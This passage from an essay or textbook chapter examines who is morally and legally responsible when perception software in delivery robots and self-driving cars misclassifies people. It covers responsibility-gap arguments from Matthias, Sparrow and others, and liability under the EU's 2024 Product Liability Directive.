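A harder case, also invented, is set two years later. By then the manufacturer has improved its class list, lowered the threshold to 0.001 and signed a statement that it expects the fleet to fail to stop for two or three people a day. A street performer, painted silver, is standing motionless on a box. The software gives "person" a score of 0.0004 and labels her a fixed obstacle. She steps down as the robot passes thirty centimetres away, and it knocks her over and breaks her ankle. The training examples include nobody painted silver, and nobody at the manufacturer had thought of such a person.

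### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if they helped cause it and meet two other conditions. They must have had some control over whether it happened, and they must have known, or at least should have known, that it could happen (Goetze, 2022, *Mind the Gap*).

The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza say a person controls an action if it comes from the person's own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to moral reasons. The engineer had this kind of control over the threshold, because he could weigh the danger to pedestrians and change the number. A stricter version of the control condition requires intending the outcome. Nobody would control a misclassification under that version, since nobody intends one, but it would also excuse a drunk driver who didn't mean to crash.

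Philosophers also disagree about when someone "should have known". Suppose the engineer never tested the system on kneeling people because the idea never occurred to him. Goetze contrasts two views of such ignorance. Michael Zimmerman holds that it is blameworthy only if it results from something the person knew was wrong when they did it. George Sher holds that people can be blamed for ignorance that comes from their own attitudes and habits. Zimmerman would therefore blame the engineer only if he knowingly skipped a test or ignored a warning, while Sher might blame him because he tends not to think about pedestrians. A manufacturer can make the dispute matter less by giving its engineers a checklist of postures, because anyone who then leaves out kneeling does so knowingly.

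The conditions fit the two accidents differently:

| | Kneeling man | Silver performer |
|---|---|---|
| What could the designers have changed? | The threshold | The distance at which the robot passes every fixed obstacle, or the training examples |
| What did they know? | Nothing about kneeling people, though a simple test would have told them | That the robot would fail to recognise some people, but not which |
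| Did they take reasonable care? | No | Perhaps |

### Matthias's argument, premise by premise

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, gave the responsibility gap its name. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
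2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who has control. The operator is responsible while the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine has no such fixed description. Its rules come partly from its surroundings, nobody can read them off a neural network's weights, and it may go on changing them in use.
4. Supervisors can't always make up for this, because the machine may be too fast for them or have information that they lack.
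5. So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and it would be unjust to blame anyone for them.
6. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that morality and the law face a gap that their traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The third premise only partly fits the delivery robot. Several of Matthias's examples learn while they work, such as a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The robot's weights, however, don't change once it leaves the depot. The manufacturer can test the finished network on any picture, and could have tested it on a silver-painted performer, but it can't test every picture, so it can't rule out surprises.

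Another of Matthias's examples is closer to a misclassification. A network is used to detect lung cancer cells in microscope images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its makers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this causes more false alarms, and a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. Matthias argues that the programmer isn't responsible, because he was right to favor the less harmful kind of error and everyone knew the machine's limitations. That seems right about blame, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that programmers have lost control, because somebody chose which errors the network would tend to make, can explain the choice, and would deserve blame for choosing badly.

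Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a long radio delay, and loses it in a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He needs to explain why the same outcome is more troubling when the vehicle has learned to steer itself. One possible reason is that the sandstorm was bad luck, whereas somebody decided to hand the steering to a machine. But an investigator can then question whoever made that decision.

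### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow asks whom to put on trial, and considers the people who built the system, the officer who sent it and the machine itself.

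Sparrow argues against holding the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's passage the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow reasons that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its designers and commanders can properly be responsible for its actions. If the officer were held responsible anyway, he would sometimes carry the whole responsibility for acts he didn't control. Blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it.

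Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias doesn't use, that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, respect for enemies requires at least this much, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He accepts that there can be accidents for which nobody is responsible, but argues that using a kind of weapon is wrong if it typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

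The argument doesn't apply directly to misclassifications, because Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft made no targeting error. In his example, it knew that the soldiers were surrendering and had its own reasons for killing them, whereas a robot that mistakes a performer for a bollard has no reasons for hurting her. Sparrow also thinks that weapons which only find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was not autonomous in his stronger sense, but his point about the relatives still applies, because the published accounts left nobody to answer for the battery's criteria.

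### Choosing the policy but not the label

The robot's designers decided how closely it should pass fixed obstacles and on which streets it should work, although they neither chose nor controlled its labelling of the performer as a bollard. If they had set the passing distance at sixty centimetres instead of thirty, she might have stepped down unhurt.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, defends this kind of reply with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The chapter holds the driver responsible despite the loss of control, because the driver knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. It applies the same reasoning to an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the occupant of a self-driving car, and holds that people who take a risk accept responsibility for it.

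In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object to a similar argument. They point out that knowing something might go wrong isn't enough to make someone responsible, since a tourist who takes sensible precautions isn't responsible for being mugged. The example is a little unfair, because the tourist puts only himself at risk and the mugger is plainly to blame. But the objection also works with a healthy, careful driver who kills someone through sheer bad luck. She also knew that accidents happen, and most people wouldn't blame her.

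The driver with epilepsy probably seems different because the danger was greater and easier to avoid. If so, controlling the policy makes designers blameworthy only when the policy was unreasonable. The manufacturer's choice of thirty centimetres may have been unreasonable. Doubling the distance has almost no drawback on a wide pavement, though on a narrow one it could push the robot into the road.

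### Foreseeing errors without foreseeing this one

The manufacturer had never imagined a silver performer, but it had signed a statement that two or three people a day would go unrecognised. Matthias argues in a footnote that such statistics don't help decide who is responsible for an error, because they describe how well a machine usually performs and don't guarantee that it will make no errors.

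A small calculation suggests that he dismisses them too quickly. The fleet passes 25,000 objects a day. If one object in a million is a person painted silver, the fleet meets one every 40 days on average, but a test on 10,000 objects has only about a 1% chance of including one. If there are 1,000 equally rare kinds of object, such as people inside carnival dragons and people asleep under cardboard, the fleet meets 25 of them a day. The designers can't list them all in advance, but they can be sure that the robots will keep meeting things nobody has tested.

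They can also take precautions without knowing which surprise will occur, for instance by having the robot slow down near every obstacle tall enough to be a person. Someone who fires a gun into a wood is to blame if he hits someone, even though he didn't know whom he might hit.

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) answers the objection from unpredictability in a similar way. If nobody can predict what a machine will do, using it for something dangerous is reckless, and those who do so are responsible for the result. If its makers have tested it until it is reliable but can't rule out harm, it is like any other risky tool. Responsibility then depends on how likely and how bad the harm was, and on whether everyone took due care. Köhler sees no moral difference between exposing a bystander to a 5% risk from a dog and to the same risk from a machine.

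Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, starts from a harder example, in which a self-driving car takes a detour down a street where trees cast striped shadows. A small child runs out from behind parked cars, and the shadows delay the car's sensors by a few seconds. The car then asks its owner to take over, but she has too little time, and the car injures the child. Porter suggests that nobody was negligent in failing to foresee this. One could dispute that, since trees cast striped shadows every sunny day and the designers must have known how long people need to take over.

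Her solution is to ask two questions. The first is to whom the harm is attributable, meaning whose choices it allows others to judge. She answers that it is attributable to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate the task to the machine, including Jacinta and the people who designed and approved the car, even though they had no control or knowledge at the moment it happened. The second question is whether they are to blame. They are if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the machine didn't justify the risk. In the performer's case, the second ground depends on whether delivering groceries by robot is worth two or three failures a day to stop for someone. The people who signed the statement had rated how bad a miss and a needless stop would be, but the form didn't require them to say what the deliveries were worth.

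### The dog-handler comparison

People have long used animals that act on their own and can't be blamed. Köhler proposes judging robots by the norms for working dogs. Someone who trains a dog for sale must train it well enough for the job, give the buyer reasonable control over it and explain its dangers. The person using the dog must know the risks and keep it from harming bystanders.

The philosopher Deane Baker makes a similar comparison in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*. A British training card for defence researchers, *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, builds on it with the example of dog-sitting for a neighbour. If the neighbour's note lists feeding times and a favourite toy but doesn't mention that the dog dislikes postmen, the sitter is still responsible for a bite, but the neighbour shares that responsibility.

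Applied to the delivery robot, the comparison looks like this:

| With a dog | With the robot | What they owe others |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder and trainer | Manufacturer | Adequate training, and an honest account of whom the robot fails to recognise |
| Owner | Delivery company | Suitable streets, and not ignoring complaints |
| Handler | Supervisor | Attention, as far as the task and the controls allow |

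The manufacturer might be like the neighbour with the short note. If it knew the robot had trouble with people standing still and didn't tell the delivery company, the company had no reason to avoid the square where performers work.

The comparison with dogs has weaknesses, though. A dog that bites someone hasn't mistaken that person for an object, as a robot might. People have a good idea of what makes dogs dangerous, but a neural network can fail in ways that nobody would guess from watching it succeed. Bad training also affects only one dog, whereas a software fault is present in every robot in the fleet. Köhler adds that designers have far more control over a robot than trainers have over a dog, so stricter norms should apply to designers.

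The training card goes further than Köhler in stating that accountability for a dog is never in doubt, even if the animal "goes rogue". That may be true of who has to explain and put things right, but that person isn't necessarily to blame. If a well-trained dog on a short lead bites someone for no apparent reason, its handler may have done nothing wrong. Köhler calls such cases accidents, and would say the same of a robot whose makers and users had all taken due care.

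### Taking responsibility without being to blame

The performer in hospital may want more than to be told it was an accident. Goetze argues that the people who built the robot owe her more, even if none of them is to blame. He compares them to the parents of a child who pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told off the child, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

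Goetze calls the parents' connection to their child's behaviour "moral entanglement". It arises where nobody can clearly separate what one person did from what someone or something else did. Engineers are entangled with a robot because they chose its training data, decided when its training was complete and shaped how it responds to its surroundings. When the robot hurts someone, the engineers should help to put things right, explain what happened and change the system.

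This captures something that blame leaves out. An engineer who visits the performer and explains how the network came to mistake her for an obstacle does her some good, without having to pretend that he was negligent. But Goetze also holds that the duty is stronger the more central the connection is to someone's identity. An engineer who identifies strongly with her work would then owe the performer more than a colleague who made the same decisions but cares only about his salary, and it seems odd that caring less could reduce what he owes.

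*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) avoids this problem by making the duty to answer depend on what people did and what their job required. Someone must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they weren't at fault. Kiener models this on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The child's parents may ask the driver to account for what happened, and it would be callous to reply that it had nothing to do with him. A short answer may be enough, for instance that he did his best and couldn't prevent it.

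By this test, the engineer, the test manager and the delivery company all have to answer to the performer. Kiener concludes that robots lead to too much responsibility, not too little. Nobody can question everyone involved, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone can resolve this by volunteering to answer, because others can then fairly hold that person to account.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer in advance to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this scapegoating, and note that most users of ordinary machines have no high office to put at risk. The objection is fair if the volunteer has no power over the robot, but it has less force if the volunteer is the manufacturer's head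 of safety and can delay the release. Accepting responsibility would give her a strong reason to read the test results before signing.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke prefer to assign responsibility through rights. A person may move about freely because she respects the same freedom in others and can be punished if she doesn't. A robot can do neither, so it has no right of its own to act freely in public. Its user lends it her right and takes on the duties that come with it. This would make the delivery company responsible before a robot left the depot. The company would have a reason to buy safer robots, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the network, and only the effect on sales would give the manufacturer a reason to do so.

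### Many hands

Suppose that an earlier version of the robot labelled a wheelchair user as a bollard and hit her. Four people at the manufacturer contributed:

| Person | What they did | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Told annotators to mark "anyone on foot" | Had not thought of wheelchairs | Changed one phrase |
| Annotator | Followed the guide and reported a doubtful picture | Could see that she was a person, but not what the robot would do | Little more |
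| Test manager | Reported that 97% of labels were right, and left out the 40% for mobility aids | Had both figures | Added a line to the report |
| Executive | Refused to delay the release by a month | Had the 97% and a warning that rare classes needed more tests | Allowed the month |

Each of the four parties involved can blame the other three. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which differs from a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to find out who was responsible for what.

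Kiener, following Zimmerman, argues that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, because other people's wrongdoing does not excuse one's own. On this view, the blame is not divided into shares, with a quarter for each of the four. The test manager left out a figure that she had in front of her, and she would be no less to blame if the executive had been twice as reckless. The annotator's position is different because he used the only means he had.

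The table doesn't show whether the test manager's job was fair. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a duty assigned to a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If her bonus depended on releasing the robot on time, her job failed the last criterion. She was still wrong to leave out the figure, but whoever designed the bonus would share the blame.

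Kiener's worry about arbitrariness seems less serious here. An investigator can reasonably begin with the people who had the most information and the most power to act on it, in this case the test manager and the executive. Kiener allows that people with more responsibility may have to answer first.

### Blaming the company

Sometimes a company makes a bad decision although each person in it answered reasonably. Suppose three managers have to decide whether to release the robot, and they agree that it must both detect people reliably and stop quickly enough:

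| | Detects people reliably? | Stops quickly enough? | Safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the two technical questions and releases the robot when both get a majority, it will release a robot that two of its three managers consider unsafe. Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases with this structure in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. That is one reason to treat a company as something that can itself be blamed.

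Porter and colleagues also count institutions among the things that can be morally responsible, but on a weaker understanding, in which a company's moral agency is just that of its members. If no member did anything wrong, the company can't be blamed either, so blaming the company can't fill every responsibility gap. On List and Pettit's view, the company could still be at fault for a procedure that ignored its managers' overall judgment of the robot.

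In practice, the two views often both lead to asking who set up the procedure and who could have changed it. A company can apologise and change how it decides, and a town council can withdraw its permit. But a company that accepts all the blame can shield an executive who deserves some of it. Matthias now emphasises corporate power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

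### Meaningful human control over a class list

The replies so far look for someone to hold responsible after an accident. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) addresses how to design a system so that there will be such a person. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and the paper bases its definition on Fischer and Ravizza's account of control. Under this definition, a system that meets two conditions is under meaningful human control even if nobody is standing by to stop it.

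The tracking condition requires a robot to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A class list can make this impossible. The manufacturer's engineers surely agree that a robot shouldn't block a wheelchair user's way. But if the list has only "person" and "obstacle", the robot can't adjust its behaviour for a wheelchair user, however well its sensors work, so it can't respond to the engineers' reason. Giving a supervisor a stop button wouldn't make the robot respond to that reason.

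Adding the class isn't enough either if the software recognises only 40% of people with mobility aids. But one mistake about a silver performer doesn't show that the robot fails the condition. Fischer and Ravizza don't require people to respond to every good reason on every occasion, and it would be strange to demand more of a robot. People again have to decide how often it must get things right, and also whose reasons count. The delivery company wants the robot to keep moving and the wheelchair user wants it out of her way, and it can't do both at once.

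The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose an engineer knows about the 40% but thinks safety is someone else's job, while the head of safety accepts responsibility but has seen only the 97%. Each meets only half of the condition. A release approval that included the results for each class would give the head of safety the understanding of the system that she lacks.

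These conditions don't determine whom to blame, and a system can meet both and still hurt someone. In a later paper, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened to those affected, nobody who answers to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next accident. The delivery robot's manufacturer can close the last three gaps for the performer even if nobody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that gaps can occur with systems that don't learn, and the Patriot battery, with its hand-written criteria, seems to be an example.

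### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that there may be responsibility gaps but don't think they matter much. Peter Königs argues that anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious is still blameworthy when a robot causes harm. Gaps could occur only where nobody behaved badly, so they would not remove the incentive to be careful.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar view by asking what holding people responsible is for. One purpose is to prevent the same harm from happening again, and a programmer may achieve that by fixing the software, without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm that the victim matters, which a society can also do in other ways, such as with a funeral. The first point is convincing in the performer's case, since adding silver people to the training examples would protect her colleagues better than punishing an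 engineer. The second is less convincing, because a software update doesn't show her that she mattered, and she may reasonably want somebody to explain why the robot passed so close.

Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option sacrifices something important, and the blame and guilt that follow can be a heavy burden. Handing such a choice to a machine can relieve them of that burden, though this has drawbacks. The argument doesn't fit a misclassification, because people had already weighed risks like the one to the performer's ankle against punctual delivery when they decided how many needless stops to accept for each missed person. The robot only applies their number, so they can't pass the choice on to it.

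Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that Königs's position contradicts itself, because a responsibility gap is undesirable by definition, just as a calamity must bother someone to be a calamity. Champagne argues that if being able to assign responsibility is good, being unable to is bad. This objection doesn't settle much, because Königs could call the same cases "harms without a culprit" and still ask what is wrong with them.

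Champagne has a more substantial argument about incentives. If robots act in ways nobody could foresee, their makers can always excuse themselves, and the threat of blame no longer makes them careful. But he means robots that are autonomous in a strict sense close to free will, so that their decisions have no causal link to what their makers did. The delivery robot isn't autonomous in that sense, because its label for the performer followed from the picture and the weights, and the weights followed from the training examples people gave it. The worry about incentives still applies to it in a milder form. A manufacturer that tests less will foresee less, so if ignorance were always an excuse, it would have a reason to avoid testing. The knowledge condition includes the words "or should have known" to rule out that excuse.

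### Whom people blame

In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 students play a game with a humanoid robot. The robot misjudged how well each student had done, so the student lost a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held the robot morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than a person but more than a vending machine.

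Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a person who did the same task. But they were more likely to think the person had duties and should take responsibility for what happened next.

How much blame a machine gets also depends on who else made a mistake. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described to participants fatal crashes of cars that a person and a machine drove together. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. The public may therefore pay too little attention to the software in cases like the Tempe crash, where both the software and the operator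 failed.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) presented Sparrow's war crime scenario to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible and partly excused the humans involved.

These results don't settle who deserves blame. If most people blame a robot that can't understand or respond to blame, they may be mistaken, or they may only mean that it caused the harm. The results also change with the story, and participants who read a paragraph about a crash can't see the test reports. People blame the machine less when a human also made an error, but this looks more like a bias to correct for than a moral insight, since the driver's carelessness doesn't make a software defect any smaller.

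The experiments are relevant to arguments that appeal to what everybody thinks. Goetze presents taking responsibility as part of ordinary moral practice, and Porter expects most people to share the intuition that humans must be responsible for what machines do. If a large minority is content to blame the robot, a manufacturer could benefit from encouraging this, for example by giving the robot a name and a face.

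### Cases that remain hard

Suppose the manufacturer does everything its critics asked. It tests its robots on people in costumes, programs them to stay sixty centimetres from obstacles wherever there is room, and warns the delivery company about people who stand still. The failures fall to one a month. Then a robot mistakes a man for a hedge and injures him while he is wearing a fashionable coat that went on sale the week before.

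*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that there may be a gap if the consequences of using a machine were unforeseeable. But the coat was unforeseeable only as an object. That the robot would sooner or later take some person for an obstacle was entirely foreseeable, as it nearly always is with misclassifications. The team knew of the risk, reduced it as far as it reasonably could and went ahead. What to say about the injury then depends on the theory:

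| Philosopher | Likely verdict on the careful team |
|---|---|
| Matthias | There is a gap, because nobody had enough control over the label |
| Köhler | It was an accident, as can happen with any reasonably safe tool |
| Porter | The injury is attributable to those who chose to use the robot, but they are to blame only if the deliveries didn't justify the risk |
| Kiener | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against such injuries must answer to the man |
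| Goetze | The engineers should apologise, help and explain, although they aren't to blame |

Assuming the deliveries were worth the risk, none of the five would blame the team. They disagree about whether anything is missing when nobody is to blame, and about what the team owes the man. If the manufacturer changes nothing and a second person in the same kind of coat gets hurt a month later, all five would blame the manufacturer, because it already knew about the problem.

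In another case, an update would cut the fleet's failures from three a day to one, but tests show that the new version sometimes misses people under large umbrellas, whom the old one always recognised. The manufacturer installs it, and a robot injures a woman with an umbrella. The designers had control, knew about the danger to people like her, and very likely made the right decision. They can tell her that two other people a day are safer, but she is entitled to ask why she should bear the harm, and whether anyone tried to fix the umbrella problem first.

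End-to-end models can involve even more people. Suppose a car has learned from thousands of drivers to pass wheelchair users slightly too closely. None of the drivers ever hurt anyone, but the car copies them many times a day and eventually hits someone. The drivers contributed to the injury and had a duty to keep their distance, so by Kiener's test they may have to answer for it, although they had no idea that a machine would learn from them. It is more natural to expect the developer to answer, because it chose whose driving to copy and could have measured the distances. But most people in traffic considered this way of driving normal, and an engineer who compared the car with human drivers would have found nothing unusual.

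## Assigning legal liability

If a delivery robot misclassifies a kneeling man and breaks his wrist, a court can order the company to pay him without deciding that anyone there is to blame. To convict someone of a crime over the same accident, a prosecutor must prove much more. What the man has to show about the robot's mistake depends on the kind of case and the country.

### What a victim or a prosecutor has to prove

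In a negligence claim, the man must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and injured him as a result. The wrong label doesn't prove any of this, since careful engineers also write software that makes mistakes. He has to find a careless human decision behind it. An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a well-known test for this in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

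cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose that a test with a kneeling dummy would have cost €2,000 and exposed the misclassification, and that without it there was a 10% chance of an injury costing €60,000. The expected harm was €6,000, more than the cost of the test, so skipping it was negligent. The manufacturer can work this out from its own records, but the injured person usually can't.

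Under strict product liability, an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. They have to prove that the robot was defective, that they were hurt and that the defect caused the injury. A robot can hurt someone without being defective, so strict liability doesn't cover every accident. The dispute is about how safe the robot should have been rather than what the engineers did.

| | Negligence | Strict product liability | Criminal liability |
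|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The injured man | The injured man | A prosecutor |
| Likely defendants | Manufacturer, delivery company, supervisor | Manufacturer, component makers, importer | A person, more rarely a company |
| What the case must show about the mistake | Somebody's carelessness led to it, or to the robot acting on it | A robot that acts on such mistakes is less safe than it should be | Somebody ignored or badly misjudged a serious danger |
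| How sure the court must be | More likely than not, though some countries require more | The same | Sure beyond reasonable doubt |

### Who paid and who was punished after Tempe

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, so no court decided in their case whether the software was defective or the engineers negligent. In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture eight months later.

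In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

To convict someone of negligent homicide, Arizona prosecutors must prove that the defendant caused the death through a gross failure to notice a serious risk. At a trial, the safety driver's lawyers could have pointed to the software and to the emergency braking that Uber had switched off. Endangerment means recklessly putting someone in serious danger, whether or not harm follows, so her plea to that charge did not settle what would have happened if she had watched the road.

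Prosecuting a company is harder when the failings are spread across many people. One engineer may have written the code that discarded the tracking history, and a manager may have removed the second operator, and neither may have committed a crime. In many legal systems, the prosecutor must also identify a senior person whose state of mind counts as the company's.

### The European Union's new product liability law

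The EU has had strict product liability since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the old rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Each robot counts separately, so two robots of the same model can fall under different laws if the manufacturer sold one in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. A software update can also bring an older robot under the new rules if it changes the robot so much that the law treats it as a new product.

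Suppose the manufacturer sold the robot in January 2027, in a country that has adopted the directive into its own law, and the man with the broken wrist sues.

A claimant can treat the robot's software as part of the product without further argument. Article 4 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lists software among products. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this holds however a company supplies the software, including over a network, and a developer of AI systems counts as a manufacturer.

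Under Article 8 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a defective robot can sue its manufacturer. If another company supplied defective perception software, the injured person can sue that company too, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can sue the importer. Where several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any one of them and leave the companies to divide it (Article 12).

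Running the robots doesn't by itself put the delivery company on the list, so he would have to sue it for negligence. But the company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a robot outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Typing a new class into an open-vocabulary detector might be such a modification. However, a change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A manufacturer that sells the ability to add classes as a feature will find it hard to deny that it consented to customers adding them.

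Under Article 9, once the man has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The robot's log would include the score of 0.55, and the release approval would show who accepted a threshold of 0.60. According to the recitals, the court can also require the manufacturer to compile new documents from the evidence it has and present them in an understandable form.

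### Whether the robot was defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect. Under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers, so a warning sticker reading "may not recognise kneeling people" would be no defence.

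The man's lawyer will argue that anyone pushing a trolley would have seen him. The manufacturer will reply that no perception system recognises everybody, and that its fleet injures fewer people than delivery cyclists do. The directive doesn't settle whether a court should compare the robot with a human, with other robots or with its own overall record. The man should win on any of these comparisons, because the software rated him more likely to be a person than an obstacle and the robot still passed him at thirty centimetres.

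The manufacturer later lowered the threshold to 0.001. Under the directive, a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective, so companies have less reason to delay an improvement for fear that it will be used against them in court. Courts do take a recall into account, but it doesn't create a presumption of a defect.

The burden of proof stays with the man, but Article 10 lets the court presume some of what he has to prove:

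| What the court presumes | When | Example with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose | It refuses to hand over the test results |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | It lacks logging equipment that the law requires |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | It accelerates into a queue of people |
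| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | It fails to stop for people, and someone breaks a wrist |
| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and what the claimant alleges is likely | Nobody can explain why the network produced the label |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The kneeling man hardly needs the last one, because the log already shows what went wrong. It matters more for someone injured by an end-to-end model, since there may be no label or threshold to point to. The recitals name machine learning as a source of difficulty and state that the claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove.

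It's less clear how much this presumption adds. Where courts normally require a claim to be more likely than not, showing that a defect is "likely" may be no easier. The presumption helps claimants more in countries that usually require near certainty. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, an overview by the law firm Jones Day, reports that Sweden thinks the presumptions reverse the burden of proof in practice, although the directive's recitals describe them as a way to avoid doing so.

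Under Article 13, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the victim by blaming a third party, such as the supervisor who was reading messages, though national law may let it recover some of the money from that party. The victim's own fault can reduce the sum, but tying a shoelace on a pavement hardly counts as fault.

### Defences, and the silver performer

Article 11 gives manufacturers several defences, but most would fail here. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. Complying with the law is a defence only if the manufacturer proves that compliance caused the defect, and no law required a threshold of 0.60.

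A more promising defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer's engineers knew. An afternoon of testing with a dummy would have revealed the problem with kneeling people, so the defence fails in the man's case.

The street performer painted silver is harder. That the manufacturer hadn't thought of her is a poor excuse under the directive, because others could have photographed a silver performer and run the software on the picture. The performer would still have to show that the robot was defective, and the result may depend on how the court describes the defect:

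- If the defect is "does not recognise people painted silver", the manufacturer can argue that no robot recognises everybody and that the public can't expect it to.
- If the defect is "passes thirty centimetres from tall objects that might be people", it was easy to discover and cheap to correct.

The manufacturer's statement accepting two or three failures a day would help her with the second description. Some companies may decide it's safer not to write such statements, but the court can hold silence about known risks against them. Where the law requires logs, a robot is presumed defective if its logs can't be produced. A company that never measured its failures for wheelchair users, however, has nothing to disclose about them.

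EU countries may abolish the state-of-knowledge defence. Jones Day reports that, as of June 2026, Finland's draft law left it out, as Finnish law has long done, while the German and Swedish drafts kept it. Ten countries had published drafts by then, but only Hungary had passed its law. The deadline for passing these laws is 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, but the courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

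### Whether a labelled dataset is a component

Suppose the robot hit a woman in a wheelchair because annotators had followed the old labelling guide's instruction to mark "anyone on foot". The manufacturer had bought the labels from another company. Whether she can sue that company under the directive depends on whether a labelled dataset is a component or only information, and the directive's text supports arguments for both readings.

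Article 4 defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it. A dataset is intangible, and a robot depends on it as much as on the camera to recognise wheelchairs. The recitals also treat some data as components, such as a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, which counts as a "related service" because the system can't work without it.

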